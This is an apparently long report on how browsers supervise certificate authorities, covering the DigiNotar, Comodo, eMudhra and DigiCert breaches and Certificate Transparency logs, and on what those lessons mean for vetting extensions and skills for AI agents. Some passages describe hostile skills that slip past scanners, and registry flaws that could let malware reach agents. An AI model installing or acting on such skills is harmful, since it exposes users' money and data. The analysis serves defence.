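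Some rule-breaking had a commercial motive. Serrano, Hadan and Camp reviewed more than 1,300 incidents in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI's Known Incidents)* and found several CAs whose business models put issuing certificates ahead of following the rules.

### Audits that miss problems

CAs had to be audited every year to stay in Chrome's root store, yet Google found years of failures at Entrust. The Observatory, which covers 1,690 incidents from 2014 to 2025, suggests that much of the detection happens outside these audits. Root programmes found 52% of the incidents, outside automated tools found 14%, and the CAs themselves found 9%. The summary doesn't explain how the remaining quarter were found, so auditors may account for some of them. The company behind the Observatory sells compliance tools and benefits if CAs appear to monitor themselves badly, but anyone can check the underlying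 reports.

Audits find problems. In early 2026, the Swiss CA SwissSign had 14 open reports from a single batch of audit recommendations, on subjects such as firewall reviews and backup testing. Such checks matter, but a CA that tests its backups can still issue a certificate that breaks the rules. Audits seem better suited to checking whether an organisation has proper procedures than to finding individual mistakes. Software that reads every certificate is more useful for finding those.

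The supervisors are also stretched. The number of incidents has roughly doubled since 2017. Mozilla commented on 79% of them that year but only 8% in 2025, when Google commented on 18%. Both companies may have read many more without commenting, but a CA is likely to take an incident more seriously if a browser maker asks about it publicly.

### Root stores that disagree

Browsers can reach different decisions about the same CA. Ma and colleagues measured how quickly other root stores followed when Mozilla removed a CA for urgent security reasons. Microsoft dropped CNNIC, a Chinese CA that had enabled another company to issue false certificates, 944 days after Mozilla did. Microsoft still trusted the French CA Certinomis 607 days after Mozilla removed it. Operating systems that copied Mozilla's list often lagged too, and Amazon's version of Linux was typically more than four significant updates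 behind.

Copying Mozilla's root store also caused a problem when Mozilla partly distrusted Symantec roots. Mozilla could reject some of a root's certificates and accept others, but many of the copies could only trust or distrust a root entirely. Debian and Ubuntu, two versions of Linux, ended up trusting those Symantec roots again.

Microsoft has also admitted CAs that failed to get into Mozilla's store. Of the 30 roots in the study that only Microsoft trusted, 11 belonged to CAs that had applied to Mozilla and either been rejected or given up. The Observatory found no comment from Microsoft on any of the 1,690 incidents, although Microsoft's store is the largest. Microsoft may supervise CAs in private, but outsiders can't judge how well.

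Some disagreement among browser makers is useful, because Mozilla's stricter decisions have exposed problems that other programmes could then act on, and because an error in a single shared list would affect every browser. However, a visitor's protection then depends on which browser and device they use, and few visitors know this.

### Google's power over other certificate authorities

According to the Observatory, Chrome has 78% of the browser market. Few CAs could survive if Chrome rejected their certificates, so Google's rules in practice bind the whole industry. On 3 December 2026, for example, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome would stop trusting one type of CA key in March, leaving owners of affected websites little more than three months to replace their certificates.

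Google also runs a CA, Google Trust Services, which competes with the CAs that the Chrome team supervises. Google Trust Services reports its mistakes in Bugzilla as other CAs do, and none of the studies here shows that Google has treated it leniently. Still, a rival CA that Chrome removes has to appeal to Google. Google's notice about Entrust linked to dozens of incidents, so anyone who suspected a commercial motive could check the reasons against public evidence.

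### The European dispute over Article 45

The European Union tried to move some of this power to public authorities. Under its eIDAS regulation on electronic identification, national authorities approve and supervise CAs that issue qualified website certificates. These certificates name the person or organisation behind a site, much like EV certificates. Browsers did not have to give them special treatment. In 2021, the European Commission proposed Article 45 of a revised regulation, which would require browsers to recognise the certificates and display the owner's identity.

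Supporters argued that citizens should be able to see who runs a website, and that public authorities already supervised these CAs under European law. They objected to a few private companies, mostly American, deciding whether a European CA could do business on the web.

Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers opposed the text. They feared browsers would have to accept any CA a member state approved, and could no longer impose stricter security rules on it or remove it without official consent. A government could then use a compliant CA to impersonate websites and read people's traffic, including in other countries. Google's experiment with EV certificates also gave little reason to expect that displaying an owner's name would protect users.

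The final regulation, in force since May 2024, is a compromise. It requires browsers to recognise qualified certificates and display the identity in them, but leaves browsers free to secure connections and check domains as they think best. A browser could therefore rely on an ordinary certificate for the connection and use the qualified one only for the site owner's name.

Browsers can also take precautionary measures against particular certificates if they have substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. Clear evidence of a break-in would meet this standard, but years of late reports and broken promises, like Entrust's, might not. A browser that takes such measures must notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's qualified status in place, it asks the browser to end the measures.

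The Commission worried about browser makers' power to exclude a competitor, and the researchers worried about governments' power to protect a CA that spies for them. The researchers had the stronger case on securing connections, because one bad CA endangers every website. The Commission's argument is stronger on identity, where a mistake does less damage and public authorities already keep the company registers.

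### Who could keep a list of attestors for agents

Suppose a small testing company offers to review bookkeeping skills, and the accountant wants the agent to install invoice-reader only if that company has approved it. The makers of agent software would need to know whether the company reviews skills properly. They could check the company separately, leave the checking to a common body, or share the work.

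#### Separate lists at each platform

A platform could enforce its own list of attestors most easily, because its software can refuse any extension that lacks an accepted attestation. ClawHub already chooses its outside scanners, but a root programme would also let anyone apply under published rules and let the public see why an attestor was dropped.

Platforms would also have a stronger conflict of interest than browser makers. Anthropic and OpenAI review extensions for their own directories, so an outside testing company would compete with those reviews. A platform might reject the company because its reviews are poor, or because they make the platform's own reviews look careless. The company would also have to satisfy every platform separately, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

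#### The foundation that hosts MCP

The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted MCP since December 2025. Its founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, which run rival platforms, so a list under its name would look less like one company's preference, though the largest members might still dominate it.

The foundation's registry group isn't set up for the job. Under the charter that Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted in April 2026, the group handles proof of names, moderation and user reports. It doesn't rank servers for users, and the charter doesn't mention accepting outside attestors. The group had two leads, two other members and a weekly half-hour meeting. To take on more, it would need approval from MCP's core maintainers and probably paid staff. Many skills have no connection to MCP, so the foundation would have to look beyond the protocol.

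#### A shared programme with separate decisions

The web offers a model between these two. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep their own list, but CAs file their documents in one database and report incidents in one place. Agent platforms could similarly let the testing company submit its methods, ownership and audit reports once, and each platform would decide whether to accept its reviews. If one platform dropped the company, the others would see the evidence, although Microsoft's slow removals suggest they might not act on it.

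This looks like the most practical start, because each platform keeps its final decision. It would also let small platforms rely on evidence they lack the resources to gather. Most of the work would be policing the attestors, and the web is a less useful guide for that.

#### What a programme for extensions could copy

The value test would suit agent platforms well, since they have little reason to accept an attestor whose reviews nobody uses. A platform could also limit the damage from a bad attestor by restricting what it can vouch for, which the web mostly doesn't do. Chrome normally lets any CA sign for any website, but Microsoft contractually restricts some government CAs to their own government's domains. A platform could likewise accept the testing company only for bookkeeping skills, so that its mistakes couldn't put a bad browser tool on users' computers.

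Public incident reports would also be useful, once the platforms agreed on what counts as an incident. The Baseline Requirements define this for certificates, and software can often find a breach by reading the certificate. A careless review leaves no similar evidence, so if the testing company approves a skill that later changes a bank account number, people can still disagree about whether a competent reviewer would have noticed. The programme would therefore have to specify what a review includes, and check some reviews by repeating them or by submitting hostile skills as tests.

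Cut-off dates are harder for a platform to copy. An Entrust certificate from October 2024 remained useful because its statement about a domain was probably still true. If a platform drops the testing company for approving skills without reading them, the company's earlier approvals are no better than its later ones. Google had a similar concern about Symantec's oldest certificates and rejected them first. But a website owner can replace a certificate within minutes, whereas replacing invoice-reader's approval would require somebody to review the skill again.

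As of early December 2026, no major agent platform appears to run such a programme or to have published rules for outside reviewers who want to join one. The closest existing measures are the registry's name checks and the scanners ClawHub chooses for itself.

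## What happens when an attestor is compromised

Most of the CAs that browser makers removed had broken rules for years. An attestor can also fail in a single day, when an intrusion or a programming error lets outsiders sign statements in its name. They can then vouch for anything the attestor could, and their statements pass every check. If the testing company that reviews bookkeeping skills lost control of its signing key, the accountant's agent would install a hostile copy of invoice-reader as readily as the real one.

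The damage depends largely on how long the failure lasts and who notices it. Four breaches at certificate authorities left records detailed enough to compare.

| | Comodo | DigiNotar | eMudhra | DigiCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | An intruder used a reseller's account | An intruder reached the signing servers | A script produced guessable keys | An intruder collected customers' certificates through the support system |
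| Start | 15 March 2011 | 17 June 2011 | 30 April 2025 | 2 April 2026 |
| Time to discovery | Hours | 32 days for the first signs, 73 for the Google certificate | 535 days | 1 day for the first infected computer, 12 for the second |
| Who noticed | Comodo | DigiNotar, then a Gmail user in Iran | An outside researcher | DigiCert, with an outside researcher's help |
| Known misuse | One certificate seen in use | Interception of Google traffic, mostly in Iran | None known | Signed malware |

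### Comodo: a reseller's password was enough

Comodo, whose certificate business is now called Sectigo, let resellers check applicants on its behalf. On 15 March 2011, an intruder logged in to an Italian reseller's account and ordered nine certificates. They covered sites belonging to Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and Skype, and Mozilla's site for Firefox add-ons. Comodo's systems issued the certificates because the orders came from an account with permission to approve them, so the intruder didn't need Comodo's signing keys.

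Comodo noticed the break-in within hours and revoked all nine certificates. Browser makers released updates that blocked them, but the public didn't learn why until about a week after the break-in. Mozilla later said it should have told users sooner. Comodo traced the intrusion to internet addresses in Iran and saw only one of the certificates, for Yahoo, in use.

An attestor is only as secure as the weakest account that can approve something in its name. For an extension marketplace, this includes the accounts of volunteer maintainers and outside reviewers, and any automated process that can publish a version.

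### DigiNotar: six weeks of silence

The break-in at DigiNotar did far more harm. Fox-IT, the Dutch security company that investigated it, published an interim report in September 2011 and a final one, *Black Tulip*, in 2012. They give this sequence:

- **17 June 2011:** An intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers, which ran outdated software, and began working inward.
- **10 July:** The intruder issued the first false certificates, including one valid for Google's websites.
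- **19 July:** DigiNotar found certificates that did not match its records. Over the following days it revoked those it could identify, but it missed the Google one and told neither the browser makers nor the public.
- **4 August:** Large-scale use of the Google certificate began.
- **Late August:** A Gmail user in Iran saw a warning in Chrome and asked about it on a Google help forum.
- **29 August:** DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate, and browser makers announced that they would stop trusting the company.

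The intruder had issued at least 531 false certificates. Fox-IT could estimate how widely the one for Google was used because browsers that received it often checked with DigiNotar's server whether it was still valid. The server's log contained such requests from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. The number of people affected may have been different. Whoever redirected this traffic could have read their email and collected their passwords for more than three weeks.

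Chrome detected the false certificate because Google had built in a list of the keys to expect for its own sites, which is a form of pinning. Users of other browsers saw nothing wrong, and Chrome users wouldn't have either if the intruder had attacked a site that wasn't on the list.

DigiNotar had passed its audits, but Fox-IT found no antivirus software on the servers it examined, and a single weak password gave access to all the CA servers. DigiNotar kept many of its logs on the same machines, where the intruder could alter them, so nobody could compile a complete list of the false certificates. Browser makers therefore had little choice but to reject everything DigiNotar had signed, and the company was bankrupt by the end of September.

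DigiNotar chose to keep the break-in secret for weeks. If it had reported the break-in on 19 July, browser makers could have acted about two weeks before the mass interception began.

### eMudhra: eight private keys that anyone could guess

The incident at eMudhra, an Indian CA, did not involve an intruder. The CA made a mistake on 30 April 2025 during a key ceremony, the supervised procedure for creating a CA's signing keys. CAs keep these keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), devices that sign on request without revealing the key.

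Some customers wanted their data to stay in a particular region, so eMudhra planned to move the new keys to HSMs in the United States and Europe. The HSMs there came from a different manufacturer, which makes transfers difficult, so its staff wrote a script for the job and rehearsed the transfer during the ceremony. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) and the company's own explanations, quoted by Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, describe what went wrong:

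1. The HSM generated a sound key for each new intermediate certificate.
2. The script encrypted the key for transport and decrypted it again.
3. The script then read the key into the computer's memory and rebuilt it from that copy. For eight of the keys, one line of code kept only the first byte.
4. The rebuilt key had almost the same label as the original.
5. Staff sent the rebuilt key for certification by mistake, and eMudhra's root key signed it.

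A private key of this type is a whole number of up to 384 bits, which allows about 4 × 10<sup>115</sup> possibilities. A key that fits in a single byte has only 255. An outsider can compute the public key for each number from 1 to 255 and compare it with the one in the certificate, which takes almost no time. The Hacker News recovered all eight private keys this way, and they ranged from 4 to 237.

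*CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (Kumar, 2026) reports that six of the intermediate certificates were for websites and two were for signing software. Anyone who worked out the private key of a website intermediate could have issued a certificate for any site.

#### What the audits and the first incident report missed

Weak keys produce valid signatures, so the certificates passed automated format checks. Two yearly WebTrust audits also failed to catch the problem. Nobody at the ceremony had compared the certified keys with the originals, and an auditor who checked that the ceremony followed its script would have missed a fault in the script.

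A clearer warning came within five weeks. CAs publish signed lists of the certificates they have revoked. On 29 May 2025, eMudhra published lists for six of the new intermediates with signatures that didn't match the certificates. Sectigo wrote to eMudhra about the problem on 3 June, but a mail filter quarantined the message. eMudhra saw a second message two days later and published replacement lists the next morning. The company's report on the episode is in Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2025).

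eMudhra blamed a manual process that had selected the wrong key, and replaced it with an automated one. In fact, the first lists had probably carried signatures from the sound original keys. The "corrected" lists matched the certificates because eMudhra had signed them with the weak keys. The company's report gives "5-Whys" as its method of analysis, but none of its answers explains how the wrong key came to exist. After a final call for questions, Mozilla's tracker closed the case as fixed. Public reporting had brought the symptom to light, but no one asked the question that would have uncovered the cause.

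#### A free tool that almost found the keys

The eight public keys were in certificates that anyone could download and test. *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (Hanno, 2026) describes a near miss. Hanno develops badkeys, a tool that looks for insecure keys, and regularly ran it on all the CA certificates in the root programmes' shared database. In November 2025, another developer suggested testing for elliptic-curve keys with very small private values. Hanno already had a script that generated such keys for values up to 16. Adding those keys to the tool's blocklist would have exposed the key with the private value 4 eleven months sooner. But Hanno wanted a more elegant method that would cover more values, and other work took priority.

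A researcher who goes by Wayne found the keys with a different tool. On 17 October 2026, Wayne reported them to the root programmes and proved possession of all eight by signing a short message with each.

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2026 | Chrome and Firefox block the intermediates |
| 18 October | eMudhra revokes them |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them, and makers of other software receive notice |
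| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them |
| 22 October | News reports say that eMudhra will leave the website certificate business |
| Early November | eMudhra revokes eight more intermediates from the same ceremony |
| 16 November | Chrome's cut-off for new certificates under eMudhra's remaining root |

The major browsers and operating systems protected their users within three days. They can receive such a block without users installing a new version, but much other software can't. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website about the incident, lists dozens of packages that needed updates, including the certificate lists that come with Python, Go, curl and several versions of Linux. Most had a patched version, but FreeBSD and the JavaScript runtime Bun were still marked as pending. This matters for AI agents because the scripts in a skill often download files with these tools rather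 than a browser.

The public logs contained no certificates from the eight intermediates, and browsers that require logging would have refused an unlogged one. Most other software doesn't require logging, so nobody knows whether attackers used the keys against it.

#### Eight more keys

The same script had also handled eight keys of another type, RSA. On 19 October, eMudhra wrote that these keys had taken a different path through the code and were unaffected. It later found that the script had read them into memory too, though without shortening them. The Hacker News quotes eMudhra as admitting that it "cannot positively demonstrate" that the keys had stayed within its rules, because the files and logs on the ceremony computer were not reliable enough to show this. In early November, after discussions with browser makers, eMudhra also revoked the intermediates that used these keys. It listed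 195 certificates issued from them, including 29 for its own domains.

By then, Google and Mozilla had removed the root above the weak intermediates. Google still trusted another eMudhra root but set a cut-off for it. The reason, according to Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, was that eMudhra had not answered questions about its key handling in ways that "convincingly prove" the risk ended with the known weak keys. After a compromise, Google expects the CA to show that its other keys are safe. Both eMudhra and DigiNotar failed to show this, partly because the evidence was on the same machines that were involved in the compromise.

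eMudhra had been one of the few Indian CAs that major browsers trusted, as Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, notes. Its customers had to move to other CAs. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* (2026) links the case to two complaints that Indian government websites no longer loaded.

### Software signing is a closer parallel

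A false website certificate is useful mainly to someone who can redirect the victim's traffic, such as an internet provider or a government. A program's signature comes with the file, so without redirecting any traffic, an attacker can email the signed program or put it on a download page, and the victim's computer will accept it. Blocking a false website certificate ends the attack, but revoking a program's signature doesn't remove malware from a computer or recover the passwords it has stolen. Extensions resemble programs in both respects.

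#### The theft of code-signing certificates from DigiCert

A code-signing certificate ties a publisher's name to the key that signs its programs. Windows displays that name and tends to give fewer warnings about signed programs from established publishers. In April 2026, an intruder obtained extended validation code-signing certificates, the strictest grade, from DigiCert. The account below follows DigiCert's incident report, as quoted in Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026), with dates from SecurityWeek.

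On 2 April, the attacker contacted DigiCert's support team by chat and sent a ZIP file that supposedly contained a screenshot. It actually contained a Windows screensaver file, which can run as a program. DigiCert's defences blocked several attempts, but the malware eventually ran on two computers. The protection software on one was set below the company's own standard, and the other had none. DigiCert dealt with the first computer by 3 April but didn't discover the second until 14 April.

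Support staff could view a customer's account as the customer saw it. They couldn't place orders that way, but they could see the initialisation codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved and the customer hadn't yet collected. Anyone with an approved order and its code could collect the certificate. DigiCert may have checked all these customers properly, but its support system still let a thief collect their certificates.

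DigiCert revoked 60 certificates. It linked 27 of them to the attacker and revoked the rest as a precaution because it couldn't confirm that the customers controlled them. Outsiders had reported 11 of the 27 after finding them on malware, and DigiCert's investigation found the other 16. The malware was from the Zhong Stealer family, which criminals have used to steal cryptocurrency. DigiCert called itself "lucky" that a researcher had reported the misuse and kept in touch with its support team, which helped it find the second computer.

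DigiCert revoked each certificate within 24 hours of discovering the problem and dated the revocation to the day of issue, according to SANS, a security training organisation. Windows can continue to accept a signature timestamped before the revocation date, so a later date would have left some of the malware with a valid signature.

An attestor that checks identities also collects documents worth stealing. In a separate incident that summer, somebody got into a DigiCert business system that had been reachable from the internet since February 2025. Greig (2026), in *Certificate authority DigiCert reports data breach involving business customer info*, reports that the data included driving licences and passports. DigiCert knows of no misuse, but such documents could help a criminal pass an identity check elsewhere, including the one OpenAI requires of plugin publishers.

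#### Malware with valid signatures

There have been other cases like the DigiCert theft. In *Certified Malware* (2017), Kim, Kwon and Dumitraș examined 325 signed samples of Windows malware and found that 189 had valid signatures, made with 111 different certificates. Attackers most often used keys stolen from software publishers. In other cases, a CA had issued the certificate to someone posing as a real company, or to a shell company.

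The other 136 samples carried signatures that attackers had copied from legitimate programs. These signatures didn't match the files, so a proper check would have rejected them. Yet some antivirus products were less likely to flag malware once it had a copied signature. They apparently counted the signature in the file's favor without checking it properly, a lapse similar to the one behind Plugin4Shell.

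We can't tell from the study how common signed malware is, because it covers only samples that somebody had already found. But it does show that protecting the attestor isn't enough. The stranger who wrote invoice-reader probably keeps the signing key on an ordinary laptop, and a thief with that key could publish a new version that passes any check on the publisher's identity.

### How the risk grows with the number of attestors

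Suppose an agent platform accepts 50 attestors, any of which can vouch for any extension, and each has a 0.5% chance of being compromised in a given year. An attacker needs only one of them. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one attestor fails is

1 − (1 − 0.005)<sup>50</sup> = 1 − 0.995<sup>50</sup> ≈ 22%.

Over five years, the chance rises to about 71%. The 0.5% is an assumption, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. A system with many fairly reliable attestors is still unreliable if each one can vouch for everything.

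As the Comodo case showed, the risk depends on how many accounts can approve an extension. If each of the 50 attestors worked through ten resellers, and each reseller's account had the same 0.5% risk, the chance that at least one account failed would be about 92%.

#### Limits on scope

Suppose the platform limits each attestor to one type of extension, with ten types and five attestors for each. Only five attestors can then vouch for a bookkeeping skill, and the chance that at least one of them fails is about 2.5% a year. The chance of a failure somewhere among the 50 remains 22%, but a failure would affect a tenth of the extensions instead of all of them.

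Limits on an attestor's scope take little effort and work even if nobody notices the compromise. But the platform's software must reject attestations outside that scope. The limits also don't help much if the type of extension with the most dangerous access, such as control of a firm's bank payments, has the weakest attestors.

#### Two attestors for each extension

The platform could instead require approval from any two of the 50 attestors, so an attacker would have to compromise two. The chance that at least two fail in the same year is about 2.6%, almost the same as with the limits on scope. If the platform combined both rules, two of the five bookkeeping attestors would have to approve each bookkeeping skill, and the chance would fall to about 0.025%. These figures somewhat overstate the danger because the two failures would also have to overlap, though that is fairly likely if failures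 go unnoticed for as long as eMudhra's.

A second approval helps only if both attestors check the same thing. If one confirms the publisher's name and the other reviews the code, an attacker who compromises the reviewer can get a hostile skill approved under any name the attacker controls. Two reviews also cost about twice as much as one, and they delay urgent fixes.

The second attestor must also do its own checks. eMudhra sent its weak keys, which anyone could have guessed, to Sectigo as well. Sectigo was attentive enough to notice the faulty revocation lists in 2025, but it too signed the keys. Its signature gave the intermediates the backing of another CA's root, so people's software had a second way to trust them, but it didn't make the keys any safer.

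#### Causes that attestors share

The calculations above assume that attestors fail independently. In practice, several may use the same scanner, language model or cloud provider. Suppose that half of each attestor's 0.5% risk comes from a single cause that would compromise all 50 at once.

| Rule for a bookkeeping skill | Chance of failure in a year, independent causes | Half of the risk shared |
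|---|---|---|
| Any one of 50 attestors | 22% | 12% |
| Any one of five | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Any two of 50 | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Any two of five | 0.025% | 0.26% |

In the first three rows, the shared cause makes a failure less likely because it concentrates failures in fewer years. Those years are much worse, since every attestor fails at once. In the last row, the shared cause makes the risk ten times higher. Two independent failures among five attestors are very rare, so the shared cause accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk. Arrangements that look safer when failures are assumed to be independent therefore depend more on that assumption.

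Attestors of extensions already share blind spots. AIR's test skill passed every scanner that AIR tried. ClawHub and NVIDIA both use SkillSpector, so approvals from the two would be weaker evidence than approvals from two organisations with different methods. A platform that wants two approvals should ask which tools each attestor uses, and perhaps require at least one to run the extension instead of only reading it.

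### Breaches of extension registries

Extension registries have had no publicly known compromise like DigiNotar's, but researchers have found flaws in them that resemble those at certificate authorities.

In 2025, Smithery, which hosts MCP servers for publishers, had a flaw similar to Comodo's, in that one credential gave too much access. The security company GitGuardian found that a publisher could make Smithery's build system expose files from outside the publisher's own project. One file contained a credential for more than 3,000 hosted applications, most of them MCP servers. An intruder could have used it to run code on those servers and collect the access keys that users' agents sent there. Smithery fixed the flaw soon after GitGuardian reported it, and GitGuardian found no sign of abuse.

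Checking the publisher's name or the published files would not have protected users here. The publishers were genuine and the listings accurate, but someone else could have controlled the machines that ran the servers. A narrower credential for each server would have limited the damage, just as restricting an attestor's scope limits the damage if it is compromised.

The official MCP Registry had a less serious flaw that let some listings skip a check. When a publisher lists a server that comes as a container image (a packaged program stored on another site), the registry looks inside the image for a label with the server's name. The label shows that whoever made the image agreed to the listing. But if the site storing the image refused to answer because it was receiving too many requests, the registry accepted the listing without checking the label. Corgea's *MCP Registry* (2026) reproduces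 the advisory, which quotes a code comment describing this as intentional, to avoid blocking publishers at busy times.

As a result, a publisher could have listed a well-known company's image under the publisher's own name and appeared to be connected with that company. For other types of package, the registry already refused the listing if it couldn't complete the check. The maintainers rated the flaw as low severity, 3.5 out of 10. Publishers still couldn't use anybody else's name in the registry, and users would have received the company's unaltered image. The researcher who reported the flaw considered it more serious because ordinary heavy traffic could cause the registry to skip the check, even without an attacker. The maintainers' rating seems right for this case, but the same design would be dangerous in a registry that vouched for the safety of code, where a missed check could let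 malware through.

NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* tells users to download the root certificate for checking signatures from the company's skills repository on GitHub. Someone who took over that repository could replace a skill, sign the new version with their own key and replace the root certificate with a matching one. A user who then followed the instructions for the first time would see a valid signature. Users who had kept the old certificate would see the check fail, but they might assume that NVIDIA had changed its key.

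NVIDIA also tells users to confirm that the certificate comes from the expected publisher, but they need another way to find that out. Browsers solve this problem by shipping with their root stores, so a website can't supply the root certificate used to verify it. Makers of agent software could ship the certificates of accepted attestors in the same way. An attacker would then have to compromise both the repository and the agent's update system.

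## Public logs that record what was vouched for

If in 2011 independent organisations had kept public logs of every certificate, and browsers had refused any certificate missing from the logs, Google could have found DigiNotar's false certificate for its websites in July, weeks before a user in Iran noticed it.

The break-in at DigiNotar prompted work on Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that record the certificates CAs issue. Google engineers published the first specification, *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013). The logs let the owner of a domain name find out about a false certificate, but they can't stop a CA from signing one.

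### How a certificate gets into a log

Suppose the bank orders a new certificate for bank.example.

1. The CA signs a draft of the certificate and sends it to several logs, which different organisations run.
2. Each log's software checks that the draft comes from a CA on the log's list, which keeps out junk. It returns a signed certificate timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry within a set time, often 24 hours.
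3. The CA copies these promises into the final certificate and signs it.
4. When a customer opens the site, the browser checks the promises. If there are too few from logs it recognises, the customer sees an error.
5. The log operator adds the draft to the log and publishes a new signed summary of the whole log.
6. Monitors, which are programs that read every new entry, look for names that matter to the people who run them. If the bank finds a certificate it didn't order, it can ask the CA to revoke it or complain to the browser makers.

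The fourth step enforces logging. A thief would prefer to keep a false certificate out of the logs, but a browser that requires the promises will reject a certificate without them.

### The hash tree

A log can hold billions of entries, so nobody wants to download all of them to check one. The log operator therefore arranges the entries in a hash tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, illustrate this with a log of seven entries, redrawn here with simpler labels:

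```
                 root
               /      \
             P          Q
           /   \      /   \
          M     N    O     g
         / \   / \  / \
        a   b c  d e   f
```

The letters *a* to *g* are the hashes of the seven entries. Each hash above them comes from the two below it:

*a* = H(0 ‖ first entry)

*M* = H(1 ‖ *a* ‖ *b*)

H is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The leading 0 or 1 prevents anyone from presenting an inner hash as an entry. The operator signs the root. Changing any entry changes its hash and every hash above it, including the root.

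An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For the fourth certificate, the proof is the three hashes *c*, *M* and *Q*. The person checking computes *d* from the certificate, then *N* from *c* and *d*, *P* from *M* and *N*, and the root from *P* and *Q*. If the result matches the signed root, the certificate is in the log.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. When this log had four entries, its root was *P*. Someone who saved *P* then needs only *Q* to check the current log. If *P* and *Q* together give the current root, the first four entries are unchanged and in the same order. If the operator had deleted the third entry, the left half of the tree would have a different hash, and no value of *Q* would combine with *P* to give the current root.

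Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold, so an inclusion proof in a log of *n* entries needs about log<sub>2</sub> *n* hashes. With the common hash function SHA-256, each hash takes 32 bytes.

| Entries in the log | Hashes in the proof | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14 | 448 bytes |
| 1 million | 20 | 640 bytes |
| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

A consistency proof needs at most one more hash.

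Browsers generally don't check the tree. Firefox, for example, only verifies the signatures on the promises (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). An operator could deceive the browser by signing a promise and never publishing the entry, which is one reason to require promises from two logs. Anyone who has seen a promise can also ask for the inclusion proof later, and if the operator can't supply it, the signed promise is evidence of misconduct. Keeler accepts much of an earlier criticism that the design is complicated for the fairly weak security it gives in practice, but still considers the design useful.

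### When browsers began to require logging

At first, CAs could choose whether to log their certificates. A voluntary log would have missed the certificates that mattered most, since careless CAs and intruders had the least reason to use it. Browser makers made logging mandatory in stages.

| Date | Browser | Certificates that need logging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2015 | Chrome | Extended validation (EV) |
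| 1 June 2016 | Chrome | All new ones from Symantec |
| 30 April 2018 | Chrome | All publicly trusted ones issued after this date |
| 15 October 2018 | Apple's software | All new ones |
| 4 February 2025 | Firefox 135 on desktop computers | All from CAs in Mozilla's programme |
| Late 2025 | Firefox 145 on Android | The same |

Google's *Certificate Transparency* explains that in the first stage, an unlogged EV certificate lost its special status in Chrome, but visitors saw no warning. Google postponed the general rule by six months, according to the announcement *Certificate Transparency in Chrome*, and Chrome began enforcing it with version 68 in July 2018. *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs* (Korzhitskii and Carlsson, 2020) gives the date for Apple, and Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q4* (2026) gives the Android version.

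Firefox users probably benefited from logging long before Firefox required it, because few website owners would accept a certificate that Chrome rejected. Much software other than browsers still doesn't require logging, which also mattered in the eMudhra case.

### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand signed a draft EV certificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google hadn't requested. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reports that Google found the draft in the public logs, where it appeared because Chrome had required logging for EV certificates since January. The draft was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to think anyone had used it against its users. Symantec said it came from an internal test.

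The number of known certificates then grew. Symantec's *Test Certificates Incident Final Report* (2015) attributed the incident to a small number of test certificates that its quality assurance staff had issued. According to Wilson's *Symantec Test Cert Misissuance Incident* (2015), Symantec counted 23 after what it called an "exhaustive review". Google searched the logs again and found several more with "a few minutes of work". It shared them with other browser makers on 6 October. Six days later, Symantec announced another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

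Symantec had been issuing such certificates since April 2009, according to Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*. Most of the 2015 total were for unregistered domains. Issuing those had been allowed until April 2014, and Symantec failed to stop. The rest were issued because some testers could use old tools to get certificates without review, and because the staff who checked applications sometimes skipped steps when the request came from a colleague. Symantec's audit for 2015 also listed the test certificates, but the audit period ended more than two months after Google's discovery.

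Outsiders using the public logs thus found in minutes what Symantec had missed in its own review, but they could find only certificates that had been logged. Most of Symantec's certificates were not EV and did not have to be logged. Google argued that logging them would have given far more insight into the problem, so it required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. About a year later, Google decided that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's certificates.

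### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a service at the internet address 1.1.1.1 that looks up websites' numerical addresses for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina submitted them to the public logs, where anyone could have read them.

The first certificate dated from 18 February 2024, and Fina revoked it after 33 minutes. Others lasted longer. One that Fina issued on 24 May 2025 stayed valid for more than three months. The record in Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) shows how the news finally reached the company:

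- **1 September 2025:** Somebody posted about a possible false certificate on the discussion site Hacker News.
- **2 and 3 September:** Two people reported it through Cloudflare's programme for security reports, and staff misjudged both reports.
- **3 September:** A message on a public mailing list about Certificate Transparency reached the right team. Cloudflare alerted Fina and Microsoft within about 80 minutes, and Microsoft began blocking the certificates that evening.
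- **4 September:** Fina revoked those that were still valid.

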